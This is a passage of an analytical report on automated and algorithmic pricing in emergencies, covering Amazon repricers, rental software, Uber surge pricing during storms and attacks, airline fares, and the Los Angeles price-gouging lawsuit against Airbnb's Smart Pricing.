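A five-pound bag of Nishiki rice usually cost about $10 on Amazon. The Markup's *Why Am I Paying $60 for That Bag of Rice on Amazon.com?* (2020) reports that the price reached $59.99 on 21 March and had fallen to about $20 by 24 April. The price of an eight-pack of spaghetti rose from about $10 to $49.25. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who studies Amazon sellers' algorithms, asked whether such prices were due to a lack of stock or to repricing algorithms that had all raised prices to the maximums set by sellers.

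If scarcity caused the high prices, they should have fallen as sellers restocked. If the repricers were following one another, prices could have stayed at the maximum set in the repricers until someone intervened or a cheaper seller returned. A price of $59.99 looks like a maximum that someone typed into a repricer, but a seller could equally have set that price directly.

Sometimes the price on a product page rose even though no seller had changed its price. On 14 April, Amazon was selling a case of Amy's minestrone soup for its usual $38. By midday on the 15th, Amazon had sold out, and the only remaining offer was a third party's at $60. A price tracker that follows the page would record a 58% increase, even if the third party had been asking $60 all year.

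CJ Rosenbaum, a lawyer for Amazon merchants, told Soper that many of them used software that automatically raised prices when stock ran low. Amazon's algorithms penalised merchants who ran out, so raising prices protected their standing by slowing sales. In a pandemic, the same setting would raise prices on the goods people were rushing to buy. Amazon's automated systems could then lower a merchant's standing for selling out or remove its offer for charging too much. Rosenbaum had a professional interest in presenting the increases as innocent, but his account fits how repricers use stock levels.

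Some sellers also charged very high prices without any obvious help from software. Dolmetsch and Nayak describe a hardware store in Manhattan that sold a 1.2-litre bottle of hand sanitiser for $79.99 and a drugstore that charged $100 for a box of 100 disinfectant wipes. Brombach reports that Walmart, Target and other retailers left many prices largely unchanged while third-party prices for the same products soared on Amazon. Large retailers have pricing software too, so having it doesn't by itself lead to gouging. The retailers may have limited it, switched it off, or never used it for those goods.

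Researchers can identify some algorithmic sellers by how often their prices change. The Markup describes a 2016 study by Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University in which more than 500 Amazon sellers changed prices tens or even hundreds of times a day, while sellers who used traditional methods rarely changed theirs. Researchers could apply the same test to the pandemic by using 2019 price histories to sort continuing sellers into frequent and occasional repricers, then comparing the two groups' prices when Amazon ran out of masks. Cabral and Xu sort sellers by their history with the product, so it is unclear how many in each group used software.

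Even that test would not reveal why the software set a particular price. Hillenbrand and colleagues note that the exact algorithms behind commercial repricers are proprietary. One vendor, Feedvisor, advertises an "explore-exploit" algorithm that continuously searches for the best price. Such a tool might raise the price of rice because its tests showed that buyers would pay more, while a simple repricer might raise it because a rival had raised theirs. To an outside observer, both would look like a seller who changes prices very often.

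Responsibility for a price can also be shared. The seller decides to sell masks, chooses a pricing rule and perhaps sets a maximum, and the software then calculates a price within those limits. To judge the software, we need to know whether the price was higher than the same seller would have charged without it. That requires comparing similar sellers with and without the software, which the pandemic price records from Amazon don't allow.

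### Rents and rooms when demand falls

A study of rental housing does make that comparison, although its data stop just before the pandemic. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to identify which US property managers had adopted rent-setting software and when. They matched this information to annual rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the data covered more than 37,000 apartment buildings, about a quarter of which used the software.

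Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings in the same city and the same quarter of the rent range, before and after some of them adopted the software. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents than the others and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The recession result held when Calder-Wang and Kim predicted each building's adoption from software use in the other cities where its manager operated, which makes it less likely that some local feature of the building explains both its rent and its use of the software.

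Software that responds quickly to demand should produce this pattern of lower rents in the recession and higher rents in the recovery. A landlord without it may take months to notice that apartments are empty. But coordination among buildings using the same software could also explain the higher rents in the recovery. Rents were higher and occupancy lower in neighborhoods where more buildings used the same software, and a formal test favored a model in which those buildings maximized their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to each apartment's rent. The lower rents in the recession are better evidence of quick responses, because coordination would have kept rents up.

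Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of the software's rent recommendations, so the study measures the effect of adopting the software, not of letting it set rents alone. Annual data also can't show how fast rents moved. In the spring of 2020, algorithms had only a few weeks to collect new data, much less time than in a recession that unfolds over two years.

Hotels and airlines had even less time. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) explains that conventional booking systems need a long, stable history to forecast demand, and that the pandemic's sudden disruption made them less effective. Many such systems calculate a bid price, the amount a business expects to give up by selling a room or seat now instead of keeping it for a later customer. Suppose a hotel has one room left for a night next week, and past bookings suggest a 60% chance that someone will pay $200 for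 it. The bid price is $120, so the software refuses a guest who offers $90. If a lockdown cuts the chance to 5%, the bid price should fall to $10, but a system that still relies on last year's bookings will refuse the $90 and probably leave the room empty.

The paper's alternative is to calculate bid prices directly from past bookings, without a separate forecast. This removes one source of error, but past bookings still have to be a reasonable guide to future ones. The example doesn't show what hotels charged in 2020, since managers would easily have noticed the lack of guests and could override the software.

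Rental software may also have limited rent cuts. In its complaint against RealPage, the largest vendor, the US government alleged that two of the company's products had "guardrails" meant to keep rents high or minimise decreases (Federal Register, 2025). One of them, YieldStar, was among the products whose users cut rents in the 2008–10 recession. Both could be true if the guardrails were added later, or if they made the cuts smaller but still left them larger than those of landlords without software. Applying Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison to 2020 and 2021 would show which effect was stronger in a sudden collapse. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, the government's proposed settlement of November 2025 requires RealPage to remove features that limit price decreases, so its software may respond differently in the next collapse.

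## What have automated prices done in storms and attacks?

Amazon's price histories rarely reveal whether software set a price, but software calculates every fare on the ride-hailing apps Uber and Lyft. Their fares during a storm or an attack therefore show what automatic prices do in an emergency, and news reports often record how long people took to step in.

### How a surge multiplier works

Surge pricing raises fares automatically when demand for rides exceeds the supply of drivers. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, describe how it worked in 2015 on UberX, Uber's basic service. An ordinary fare combined a fixed fee with charges per mile and per minute. Uber's software compared demand with the available drivers in each area and multiplied the ordinary fare when demand at that fare was too high. It calculated the multiplier to many decimal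 places, then rounded it. A result of 1.249 became 1.2, the lowest surge a rider could see, and 1.251 became 1.3, so a $20 ride cost either $24 or $26. The multiplier never fell below 1, even when drivers were idle.

Large surge multipliers were rare. Cohen and colleagues examined nearly 50 million sessions in which someone opened UberX in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York or San Francisco. About 21% of the sessions had surge pricing, and 4.1% of those had a multiplier of 3 or more, which is less than 1% of all sessions.

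A crowd leaving a concert and a crowd fleeing a gunman affect this calculation in the same way, because both create many requests and leave few cars free.

Fares have since become harder to interpret. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber and Lyft give different customers very different prices for the same trip. A rider who sees a high fare during a storm may not know how much of it is due to the storm.

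### Hurricane Sandy and the New York agreement

Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway at the end of October 2012. Surge pricing doubled both Uber's fares and its drivers' pay, and customers accused the company of gouging, as HuffPost reported at the time. For most of 30 October, Uber then charged riders the ordinary fare but paid drivers double.

In *Hurricane Sandy / Pricing Update*, a post on Uber's blog, Casabian (2012) wrote that doubling drivers' pay tripled the number of cars on the road and cost the company more than $100,000 in one day. On 31 October Uber went back to surge pricing but waived its own fees, so drivers received the whole fare. Casabian predicted that without higher fares there would be fewer than half as many drivers.

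The claim that the number of cars tripled is valuable because figures on supply from a real disaster are scarce, but it is weak evidence. The company made it in a post defending an unpopular decision and gave no counts of cars. The storm had also just passed, so some drivers would have come back anyway. The episode does show that drivers' pay can rise while passengers' fares stay the same, provided someone covers the difference.

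In April 2014 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, wrote in a newspaper article that Uber might have broken the state's price-gouging law. He and Uber reached an agreement that July. According to Vaughan's *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*, the agreement took effect at once, ran for three years and applied during "abnormal disruptions of the market", the same trigger as in the state's statute.

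The agreement limited emergency fares to the normal range of prices Uber had charged in the previous 60 days. City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* adds that this range excluded the three highest prices charged on different days. Uber adopted a similar rule across the United States. Its *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters* says it would set each market's emergency price "after excluding the 3 highest-priced, non-emergency days of the preceding 2 months".

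In practice, the cap is the fourth-highest daily peak. Suppose we take the highest multiplier on each of the 60 days and sort them from largest to smallest:

M₁ ≥ M₂ ≥ M₃ ≥ M₄ ≥ … ≥ M₆₀, and the cap is M₄.

If the largest peaks were 4.5, 3.9, 3.1 and 2.8, emergency fares could reach 2.8 times the ordinary fare. City AM therefore wrongly reported in its opening sentence that Uber would no longer apply surge pricing in emergencies. Under the national policy, Uber also promised to give its 20% commission on surge trips to the Red Cross.

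This baseline is generous because it counts busy Saturday-night prices as normal. The 2023 New York proposal described earlier would have compared dynamic prices with the previous week's median. About 79% of the sessions that Cohen and colleagues studied had no surge, so the median multiplier would have been 1. With a 10% allowance, the limit would have been 1.1, below the smallest surge of 1.2. The same fare could therefore be well within the 2014 cap and break a rule based on the median.

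Geier (2015), in *Uber caps price hike during blizzard*, reported the caps for a snowstorm in January 2015, and Digital Trends reported those for another a year later:

| Storm and city | Service | Cap | Highest fare for a ride that normally costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, New York | Uber | 2.8 | $56 |
| January 2015, Boston | Uber | 2.9 | $58 |
| January 2015, all affected cities | Lyft | 2.0 | $40 |
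| January 2016, New York | UberX | 3.5 | $70 |
| January 2016, New York | Uber Black | 2.8 | $56 |

Lyft set its cap at a fixed number, whereas Uber based its caps on its own recent prices. One expensive evening before a storm can't raise a cap like Uber's, but it could raise California's baseline, which is the price immediately before the proclamation. Four expensive days in two months can raise Uber's kind of cap, however, so a company that surges often is allowed to charge more in an emergency than one that rarely does.

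The caps also depended on officials to activate them. Before the 2016 storm, an Uber spokesperson said that the ceiling would apply only if officials declared a state of emergency or the attorney general advised it, according to Fortune (2016). Officials have time to do this before a snowstorm that forecasters have followed for days, but nobody declares an emergency in the first minutes of a shooting. Storms also give a company time to plan other help. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, Uber offered free rides of up to $25 to and from evacuation shelters in three states, according to its *Hurricane Michael relief efforts* (2018).

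### Attacks and sudden breakdowns

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. CNN Money (2014) reported that Uber's fares rose to four times their earlier level as people rushed to leave the area. Uber first defended the increase as a way to bring in more drivers. The Conversation reported that Uber reversed course within an hour of its first message, so the surge may have lasted longer than an hour. The American cap was then five months old and did not cover Australia.

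A week later, Uber's Sydney team admitted that it had not stopped surge pricing immediately and called this "the wrong decision" (Curran, 2014, *An Apology*). The surge had started automatically, but people had decided to leave it on. Uber made rides out of the centre free and refunded all the higher fares from earlier that day.

In later attacks, Uber switched surge pricing off instead of defending it. After a bomb exploded in New York's Chelsea neighbourhood at about 8:30 pm on 17 September 2016, fares nearly doubled. Uber said it removed the increases almost immediately after learning of the explosion, according to *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing* (Roberts, 2016). It announced this on Twitter well before the complaints that Roberts quotes, so those customers may have been mistaken or may have posted long after their rides. Uber also appeared to be refunding the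 extra charges.

The attack at London Bridge in June 2017 has the clearest timeline. It began at around 10 pm, and Uber reportedly switched off surge pricing at 10:50 pm, first near the attack and then across central London. Some riders said high fares continued past midnight, according to ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack*. Uber's London manager said the company had acted as soon as it heard about the attack. Even if that is true, surge pricing could have raised fares for people fleeing for about 50 minutes before it was switched off. Uber made rides from the area free.

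When a man shot ten people on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, the city sent alerts telling people to avoid the area, and ride-hailing fares spiked. Uber and Lyft then turned off surge pricing in the neighbourhood, and Uber capped fares across the city. Davalos (2022) reports in *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* that Uber promised to work on refunds for "unintended charges" and that Lyft was adjusting fares for certain riders.

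By 2022 Uber's policy was to cap fares in the affected area immediately during a major emergency, but staff still decide whether to apply the cap. Uber runs four regional security centres that watch for such events around the clock. When staff at one of them think a major emergency may have occurred, they assess it and "may immediately cap trip pricing in the area". Fares can rise before they have made that assessment. Refunds repay riders who paid the higher fare, but they don't help people who saw a fourfold fare and decided to walk.

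Some governments have tried to shorten the delay. Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage* reports that one trip from the city centre to an outer suburb cost A$500 during the outage, and that Uber later issued refunds. After a network failure on 8 March 2023, the state government included Uber in its official process for responding to transport incidents. NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* says that Uber's security centre would have a direct contact in the state's transport control centre, and that Uber would limit surge pricing until other public transport was in place and demand had fallen. The minister expected some surge pricing to remain, to attract drivers.

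When an air-raid alert begins in Kyiv, the metro stops running between the two banks of the river, and taxi fares rise several-fold each time, according to Шульга's *Уряд і сервіси таксі домовилися про обмеження цін у Києві*. In October 2026 the Ukrainian government signed a memorandum with four taxi platforms, Bolt, Uklon, Uber and OPTI. It limits fares during alerts, transport stoppages and similar emergencies to 75% above the base tariff, according to 24 Канал's *Таксі під час тривог не зможе дорожчати безмежно* (2026). *У Києві обмежать зростання цін на таксі під час тривог* (УНН, 2026) reports that the limit stays in force for at least two hours afterwards.

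Kyiv's cap of 1.75 is much lower than the 2.8 to 3.5 that Uber used in New York, and it doesn't depend on what the platforms charged the previous month. Because an air-raid alert has an official start and end, software could apply the cap as soon as the sirens sound, without waiting for someone to decide whether an emergency has occurred.

### Does surge pricing bring out more drivers?

Uber's main defence of surge pricing is that higher fares attract drivers. The best-known evidence is *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko. The paper compares two nights in New York, the end of a sold-out Ariana Grande concert in March 2015, when surge pricing was working, and New Year's Eve a few months earlier, when it broke down. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, had access to Uber's data but was not paid.

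After the concert, the number of people opening the app near Madison Square Garden rose to four times its usual level. The price multiplier ranged from 1 to 1.8, and the number of drivers in the area as much as doubled. Requests rose less than app openings because some people saw the price and waited or left another way. Nearly everyone who requested a ride got one, after an average wait of 2.6 minutes.

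On New Year's Eve, a technical fault switched off surge pricing across the city from 1:24 to 1:50 am. The multiplier fell from 2.7 to 1, waits grew to 8 minutes and many requests failed. Hall and colleagues report in their abstract that 25% of requests went unfulfilled, but they write in the paper itself that "most were left without a ride at all". Either result is much worse than after the concert.

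The comparison is weaker evidence about the supply of drivers than people often assume. Hall and colleagues warn that they can't claim the surge caused more drivers to come, since drivers might have known when the concert would end. Surge pricing was active for only 35 of the 75 minutes they studied, so the average multiplier was about 1.2. They calculate that drivers would have earned 13% less without surge pricing. That difference may have helped, but it seems too small to double the number of drivers by itself. There are no figures on drivers for New Year's Eve, because the fault that stopped the surge also stopped the collection of that data.

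The outage is better evidence about passengers. Cohen and colleagues used the way Uber rounds its fare multiplier to measure how strongly riders respond to price. Market conditions are almost identical when the software calculates a multiplier of 1.249 and when it calculates 1.251, but riders see 1.2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so a difference in how many request a ride is probably due to the price. Expected waiting times also change at that point, so the team adjusted for them. Most of their estimates imply that a 10% higher fare reduces requests by 4 to 6%.

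If we apply the middle of that range to the whole drop from 2.7 to 1, requests would rise by about 64% with the same number of people looking for a ride. That alone could use up the free cars in a few minutes. Switching off surge pricing after an attack has the same immediate effect on fares as the New Year's Eve fault did, so waits will probably be longer too. The increase in requests may be smaller, though, because people fleeing an attack have fewer alternatives and are less likely to be put off by a high price.

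Cohen and colleagues also estimated that UberX gave riders $2.9 billion of consumer surplus in the four cities in 2015, and about $6.8 billion nationwide. The estimate compares having UberX with not having it, so it would be large even if UberX had always charged its ordinary fare. But other authors sometimes present it as the benefit of surge pricing. Spann and colleagues, for example, write that surge pricing helped match demand and supply, "resulting in an overall gain in consumer surplus of $6.8 billion".

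*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020) provides the better estimate for surge pricing itself, using Uber's data from Houston to model what would happen under uniform fares. Surge pricing raised total welfare by 3.53% of gross revenue. Riders gained 6.97%, which implies that drivers and Uber together lost about 3.4%. The gains are modest and come from ordinary city traffic, where most surges follow rush hours and nights out.

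Drivers also face different conditions in a disaster than on the night of a concert or party. The concert was safe, and its end was predictable. On New Year's Eve many drivers would rather have been celebrating, and extra money can make up for a missed party. A driver who heads towards a gunman or a bomb may be hurt, and the police may have closed the streets. The emergency may be over before a driver from another part of the city arrives.

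Taxi operators in Kyiv said that the longer an air-raid alert lasts, the fewer drivers stay online, which raises both fares and waiting times (Твоє місто, *Оператори таксі пояснили, чому під час тривог в Києві зростає вартість поїздки*, 2026). The higher fares were clearly not enough to keep the number of drivers up, though even more drivers might have left if fares had stayed flat.

Surge pricing is more promising in the days after a hurricane. After Sandy, much of New York's subway was still out of service once the wind had died down, so drivers could work in relative safety and had time to respond to higher pay. A week-long price cap after a storm could therefore prevent more rides than an hour-long cap during an attack.

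### Supermarkets and fuel

Supermarket prices have mostly risen much less in emergencies than Uber's. *Small Price Responses to Large Demand Shocks* (Gagnon and López-Salido, 2020) studied American supermarkets during labour disputes, mass relocations, and the shopping sprees around major snowstorms and hurricanes. Large swings in demand had modest effects on prices at most, even though the stores changed prices often.

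Cavallo, Cavallo and Rigobon (2014), in *Prices and Supply Disruptions during Natural Disasters*, similarly found that supermarket prices stayed fairly stable for months after the earthquakes in Chile in 2010 and Japan in 2011, even for goods with severe shortages. The number of products on sale fell by 32% in Chile and 17% in Japan. In the earlier lantern example, these supermarkets would have kept charging $60 and sold out.

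One possible explanation for such restraint is that changing prices costs money. Spann and colleagues describe a chain of 225 gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that changed its prices only twice a year, partly because of the labour needed to print new price tags. Electronic shelf labels and pricing software remove much of that cost, so shops like these might change their prices much more in the next storm than they did in the last one. This explanation doesn't fit the supermarkets that Gagnon and López-Salido studied well, because they were already changing prices frequently.

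The other explanation, which Cabral and Xu tested on Amazon, is that shops fear losing customers after the crisis. Cavallo and his co-authors found signs of this in Chile. Software that maximises this week's profit leaves out that later loss unless someone adds it. Uber's refunds and apologies suggest that the loss is real and that the company often considered it only after fares had risen.

Fuel prices jump after disasters, and they did so before pricing software was common at filling stations. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, to look for manipulation and gouging. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency reported in 2006 that sellers had generally behaved competitively and that higher costs explained the price increases, though it found a limited number of cases of gouging.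 A second report in 2011 found that crude oil prices were the main cause of a rise in pump prices.

Accounts of the rise in fuel prices after Hurricane Katrina differ, partly over how much of it to attribute to the storm. Fessenden mentions a widely cited estimate that retailers added a disproportionate markup of around 40%, whereas the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed to longer-term causes such as foreign demand. Either way, a steep rise in fuel prices after a hurricane isn't by itself a sign that algorithms are involved.

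### Air fares before Hurricane Irma

As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017, a passenger trying to book a Delta flight saw the fare rise from $547 to more than $3,200. The comedian Chelsea Handler tweeted about it to her nearly 8 million followers and called for a boycott. Fessenden reports that Delta and the passenger settled the matter amicably, and that Florida received more than 8,000 complaints about prices of all kinds during and after the storm.

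A jump like this can happen without anyone raising a fare. Airlines divide the seats on a flight into *fare buckets*, each with its own price and number of seats. Suppose a flight has two seats left at $547 and three at $3,200. A website shows the cheapest seat available, so a passenger sees $547. If someone else buys both cheap seats while she types in her card number, the next price she sees is $3,200, which the airline may have set months earlier.

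Airlines can also raise prices more actively. Their software may detect fast bookings and stop selling seats at $547 before they run out, to save the rest for people who will pay more. Or an employee may add a new, higher fare for the route. Investigators can't tell these cases apart from a screenshot, because it shows only the cheapest price at one moment. They would need to know how many seats the airline had left in each bucket, and when it last changed the buckets or the fares.

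In one analysis of fares after Irma, cited by Fessenden, prices moved much as they do for late bookings before a major holiday. This suggests that the airlines' systems followed their usual rules. It doesn't settle whether those rules were acceptable, because a family in the path of a hurricane, unlike one leaving for a holiday, may not be able to stay at home. Some airlines capped fares and added capacity as the outcry grew, so they evidently thought their usual rules were wrong for the occasion.

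Comparing supermarkets, taxis and airlines can't isolate the effect of software, because they differ in too many other ways. Taxis and planes have few seats to sell and can't store them, so their prices would probably vary more than a supermarket's even if people set prices by hand. Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of apartment buildings avoids this problem, but it covers a recession and a recovery, not a disaster. A storm would allow a similar test if some supermarkets in a town had electronic shelf labels and others still used paper.

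## Who is liable when software sets an illegal price?

Uber refunded the higher fares after the attacks in Sydney and London, so no court had to decide who was responsible for them. After the wildfires of January 2025, Los Angeles took a similar question to court by suing Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, over prices that Airbnb's own software had allegedly raised.

### The Los Angeles case against Airbnb

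Governor Gavin Newsom declared a state of emergency on 7 January 2025, shortly after the Palisades and Eaton fires broke out, and California's 10% limit on price increases took effect. The fires killed at least 31 people and drove more than 100,000 from their homes, according to *What Airbnb's LA Fires Price Gouging Lawsuit Means for STR Investors* (Lane, 2026). Many of those displaced looked for short-term rentals.

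Airbnb offers hosts a tool called Smart Pricing that automatically changes a listing's price with demand. Suppose a house cost $200 a night before the fires, so the host could lawfully charge up to $220. Smart Pricing detects a rush of bookings nearby and raises the price to $290. A family that stays five nights pays $1,450, which is $350 more than the law allows. The host owns the house and turned the tool on, but Airbnb calculated the price, displayed it and took the payment.

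Airbnb disabled Smart Pricing for Los Angeles and Ventura counties around 17 January. The city of Los Angeles sued the company on 16 July 2025, alleging that in the ten days before the tool was disabled, prices rose by more than 10% for "at least two thousand—and possibly more than three thousand" properties, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The city wants an injunction, refunds for guests and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It also accuses Airbnb of misleading guests by describing hosts and locations as verified when they were not.

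By June 2026 the city was giving a different number. The Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto's Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging* (2026) puts it at "at least 2,600 properties". Lane reports that this figure counts listings above the cap on 3 March 2025. If so, it describes prices 45 days after Airbnb switched the tool off. Some of those prices could have been left over from January, and hosts could have set others themselves. The choice of date may relate to the city's own price-gouging ordinance, which the city council strengthened on 28 February.

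If each of the 2,600 listings counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $6.5 million, or about five hours of Airbnb's 2024 revenue of $11.1 billion. The maximum would be much higher if the court counted each booking or each night.

Airbnb disputes the allegations. In a statement quoted in MyNewsLA's *LA City Lawsuit VS AirBnb Moves Forward* (2026), the company said hosts "receive an error message" if they try to raise a price more than 10% above its pre-emergency level. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, praised Airbnb's efforts in January 2025, saying "they're doing the right thing", according to LAist's *LA sues Airbnb, accusing rental platform of price gouging after January fires*. At a hearing on 22 June 2026, Airbnb's lawyer argued that no case law requires the company to "police" prices that hosts set with an "optional" tool (Varona, 2026, *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s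 Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit*).

The error message addresses only part of the city's complaint. It can stop a host from typing in $290, but the city objects mainly to prices the tool set. If the same check had applied to Smart Pricing from 7 January, the increases the city alleges would be hard to explain.

### What the judge decided

Airbnb filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss a complaint on the ground that it describes nothing illegal even if everything it alleges is true. Judge Robert Broadbelt denied the request in June 2026. Lane writes that the judge cited Airbnb's alleged ability to turn Smart Pricing off during emergencies, which supported the city's claim that Airbnb controls the prices. The judge also held that the claim could proceed even if hosts set the prices, because the city alleges that Airbnb advertised those prices and charged guests for the stays. Stempel's *Airbnb Must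 Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires* also reports this second holding.

The reasoning about advertising and charging would apply equally if a host had typed in $290 by hand, so Airbnb would have reason to check every price on its site in an emergency. It also gives platforms less reason to avoid having an emergency switch. If control of prices were the only ground for liability, a platform might be safer without a switch, since having one is evidence of control. Under Broadbelt's reasoning, a platform without one could still be liable for the prices it charges.

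The judge had to assume that the facts the city alleged were true, so the ruling doesn't find that Airbnb broke the law. The city must still prove those facts. A California trial court's ruling also doesn't bind other judges. In December 2026, Lane said the case was in discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. Airbnb's records should show which listings had Smart Pricing on and how the tool affected each price, information that outsiders lacked about Amazon's sellers in 2020.

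The federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 may also protect platforms, because it shields online services from liability for what their users post, and a listing is largely a host's post. But courts have distinguished between publishing a listing and handling the booking. Fortune (2019) reported that a federal appeals court upheld a Santa Monica ordinance that makes platforms responsible for booking unlicensed rentals. The New Orleans City Council, which won a 2025 case over the city's rule that platforms must verify listings before confirming a booking, said the court reasoned the same way. Los Angeles therefore has a stronger answer to this defence when it accuses Airbnb of charging illegal prices than when it accuses Airbnb of advertising them.

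### Sellers, platforms and software suppliers

At least three kinds of company can contribute to an illegal automated price: the seller, the platform where the sale takes place, and the firm that supplies the pricing software. Which of them is liable depends heavily on the verbs in the statute. California's governor signed amendments to the state's law on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1365* (2026) reproduces the new text. It forbids different acts for different products:

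| Product | Forbidden act | Who can commit it |
|---|---|---|
| Food, fuel, emergency supplies and other listed goods and services | Selling or offering to sell above the limit | Any person, contractor, business or other entity |
| Hotel and motel rooms | Raising the regular advertised rates above the limit | The owner or operator |
| Rental housing | Raising the price "advertised, offered, or charged" above the limit | Any person, business or other entity |

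Sellers are the easiest to hold liable because they are still the ones charging the price when software sets or recommends it. This applies both to a shop that uses automatic repricing for its batteries and to a hotel that raises its rates based on a software recommendation.

The housing rule covers platforms most broadly. It applies to prices that anyone "advertised, offered, or charged", which helps explain why Los Angeles could sue Airbnb over homes Airbnb doesn't own. The rule for goods fits a marketplace less well, because it compares the new price with the price "charged by that person" before the emergency. If an independent merchant sells water through a marketplace, "that person" most naturally means the merchant. The hotel rule names only owners and operators, so it probably wouldn't cover a booking site that raised room prices the way Smart Pricing does.

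A firm that only supplies software is harder to hold liable. If a pricing service recommends $290 for the house in the example, and the host accepts and rents it out directly, the service has not advertised or offered the house or charged a guest. If the software changes the price without waiting for the host's approval, a prosecutor could argue that the supplier itself raised the price. Airbnb is unusual because it both supplied the software and ran the platform that collected the money.

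New York's law covers every seller from manufacturer to retailer, but a software firm isn't obviously a seller. Florida's law covers sellers and their "agent or employee" too, so a platform that takes bookings on a host's behalf might count as an agent.

A seller can try to pass the cost of a penalty on to its software vendor by contract. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a September 2026 guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises businesses to make vendors explain their data sources and to cover legal compliance in their contracts. Such a contract may let the seller recover the money, but the seller remains liable to the state.

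### Does anyone have to intend the price?

None of California's prohibitions mentions knowledge or intent. A host who turned on Smart Pricing in 2023 and forgot about it can therefore break the law without knowing the price rose. This also makes cases about algorithms easier to prove, because a prosecutor needs to show only the price and the baseline and does not have to examine the code.

Intent can still affect the penalty. In a civil case under California's Unfair Competition Law, the court must impose a penalty for each violation, but it can consider how wilful the misconduct was, how long it lasted and what the defendant can afford, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 36*. An owner who switched the tool off as soon as the emergency began would have a better case for a small penalty than one who watched it raise prices for a month. In a criminal case, a court might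 require some proof of a guilty state of mind even though the statute doesn't include that requirement, which is one reason to expect civil suits over automated prices rather than prosecutions.

Under the amended law, a landlord can defend a rent increase by proving that the tenant agreed to it before the emergency, or that it directly reflects the cost of certain recent repairs. The landlord cannot use high demand as a defence, or the fact that an insurance company paid the rent.

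The law is also easier to apply to a house with a steady rent than to one whose price changes every night. For a home that someone rented in the year before the emergency, the baseline is "the actual rental price paid by the tenant". If the house in the example normally costs $200 on weekdays and $300 on Saturdays, and the last guest before the fires paid $200, an ordinary Saturday price could look like a 50% increase. Hotels have a defence for regularly scheduled seasonal rates, but the housing rule has no equivalent. Airbnb and the city may therefore disagree about how many of the 2,600 prices were over the limit.

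California legislators tried to give platforms more specific duties. Senate Bill 36 would have required housing platforms to remove a listing when law enforcement notified them that its price was illegal, according to CalMatters. It would also have required them to set up a way to report such listings. No group formally opposed the bill, and it passed both houses in September 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. He objected to a different provision, which would have let legislators end the extension of emergency protections.

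The law he signed a year later closes loopholes for landlords but doesn't impose these duties on platforms. Some landlords had avoided the earlier law's cap by offering longer leases or charging by the day, according to the bill's author in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1365* (2026). If a home wasn't available by the day in the year before an emergency, the new nightly limit is one-thirtieth of 160% of the federal estimate of fair monthly rent, or $160 a night where that estimate is $3,000.

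### Other cases after the fires

Suing a platform also saves the city a lot of work. By December 2025, its lawyers had investigated more than 1,100 complaints about rents and sent about 500 letters telling owners and agents to stop, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Public Report Re: Price Gouging* (2025). They had recovered about $100,000 for tenants by October 2025. The one case against Airbnb covers more than twice as many properties as there were complaints.

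The city's reports on its other cases don't mention pricing software, but they give some idea of what a company may have to pay. Blueground, which rents out furnished homes for a month or more, agreed to refund every customer it had overcharged and pay $1.2 million in penalties. A five-year injunction also requires it to take steps to prevent gouging in future emergencies, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Public Report Re: Price Gouging* (2026). The owner of the Langham hotel in Pasadena agreed to pay $320,000 to settle a suit by the county's district attorney, according to ABC7's *Owner of Pasadena's Langham hotel to pay $320K to settle price gouging lawsuit* (2026).

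Two more of the city's suits were still pending in June 2026. In one, the city accuses a group of individuals and companies of raising some rents by up to 113%. In the other, which concerns homes for people whose insurers were paying, it accuses 911 Housing Solutions of subletting one house for 126% more than its earlier rent (Los Angeles City Attorney, 2026, *LA City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Continues to Enforce Price Gouging Laws*).

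Private groups, as well as officials, can sue. A tenants' organisation sued several landlords over alleged increases of 25% to nearly 50%, and in July 2025 a judge let the case proceed, according to the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Court Rejects Landlords' Attempt to Dismiss Price-Gouging Lawsuit Following Wildfires* (2025). The organisation had found the landlords in a public spreadsheet of suspicious rents. Anyone with a program that collects prices from a website could compile a similar list for short-term rentals.

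The city prosecuted the owners of an animal boarding business, but the case ended after it emerged that no customer had paid an excessive fee. The law also forbids offering an illegal price, so prosecutors may not have needed to show that anyone paid one. Whether guests paid illegal prices may still affect how much Airbnb owes, because only those who did have anything to get back.

### Amazon and its merchants

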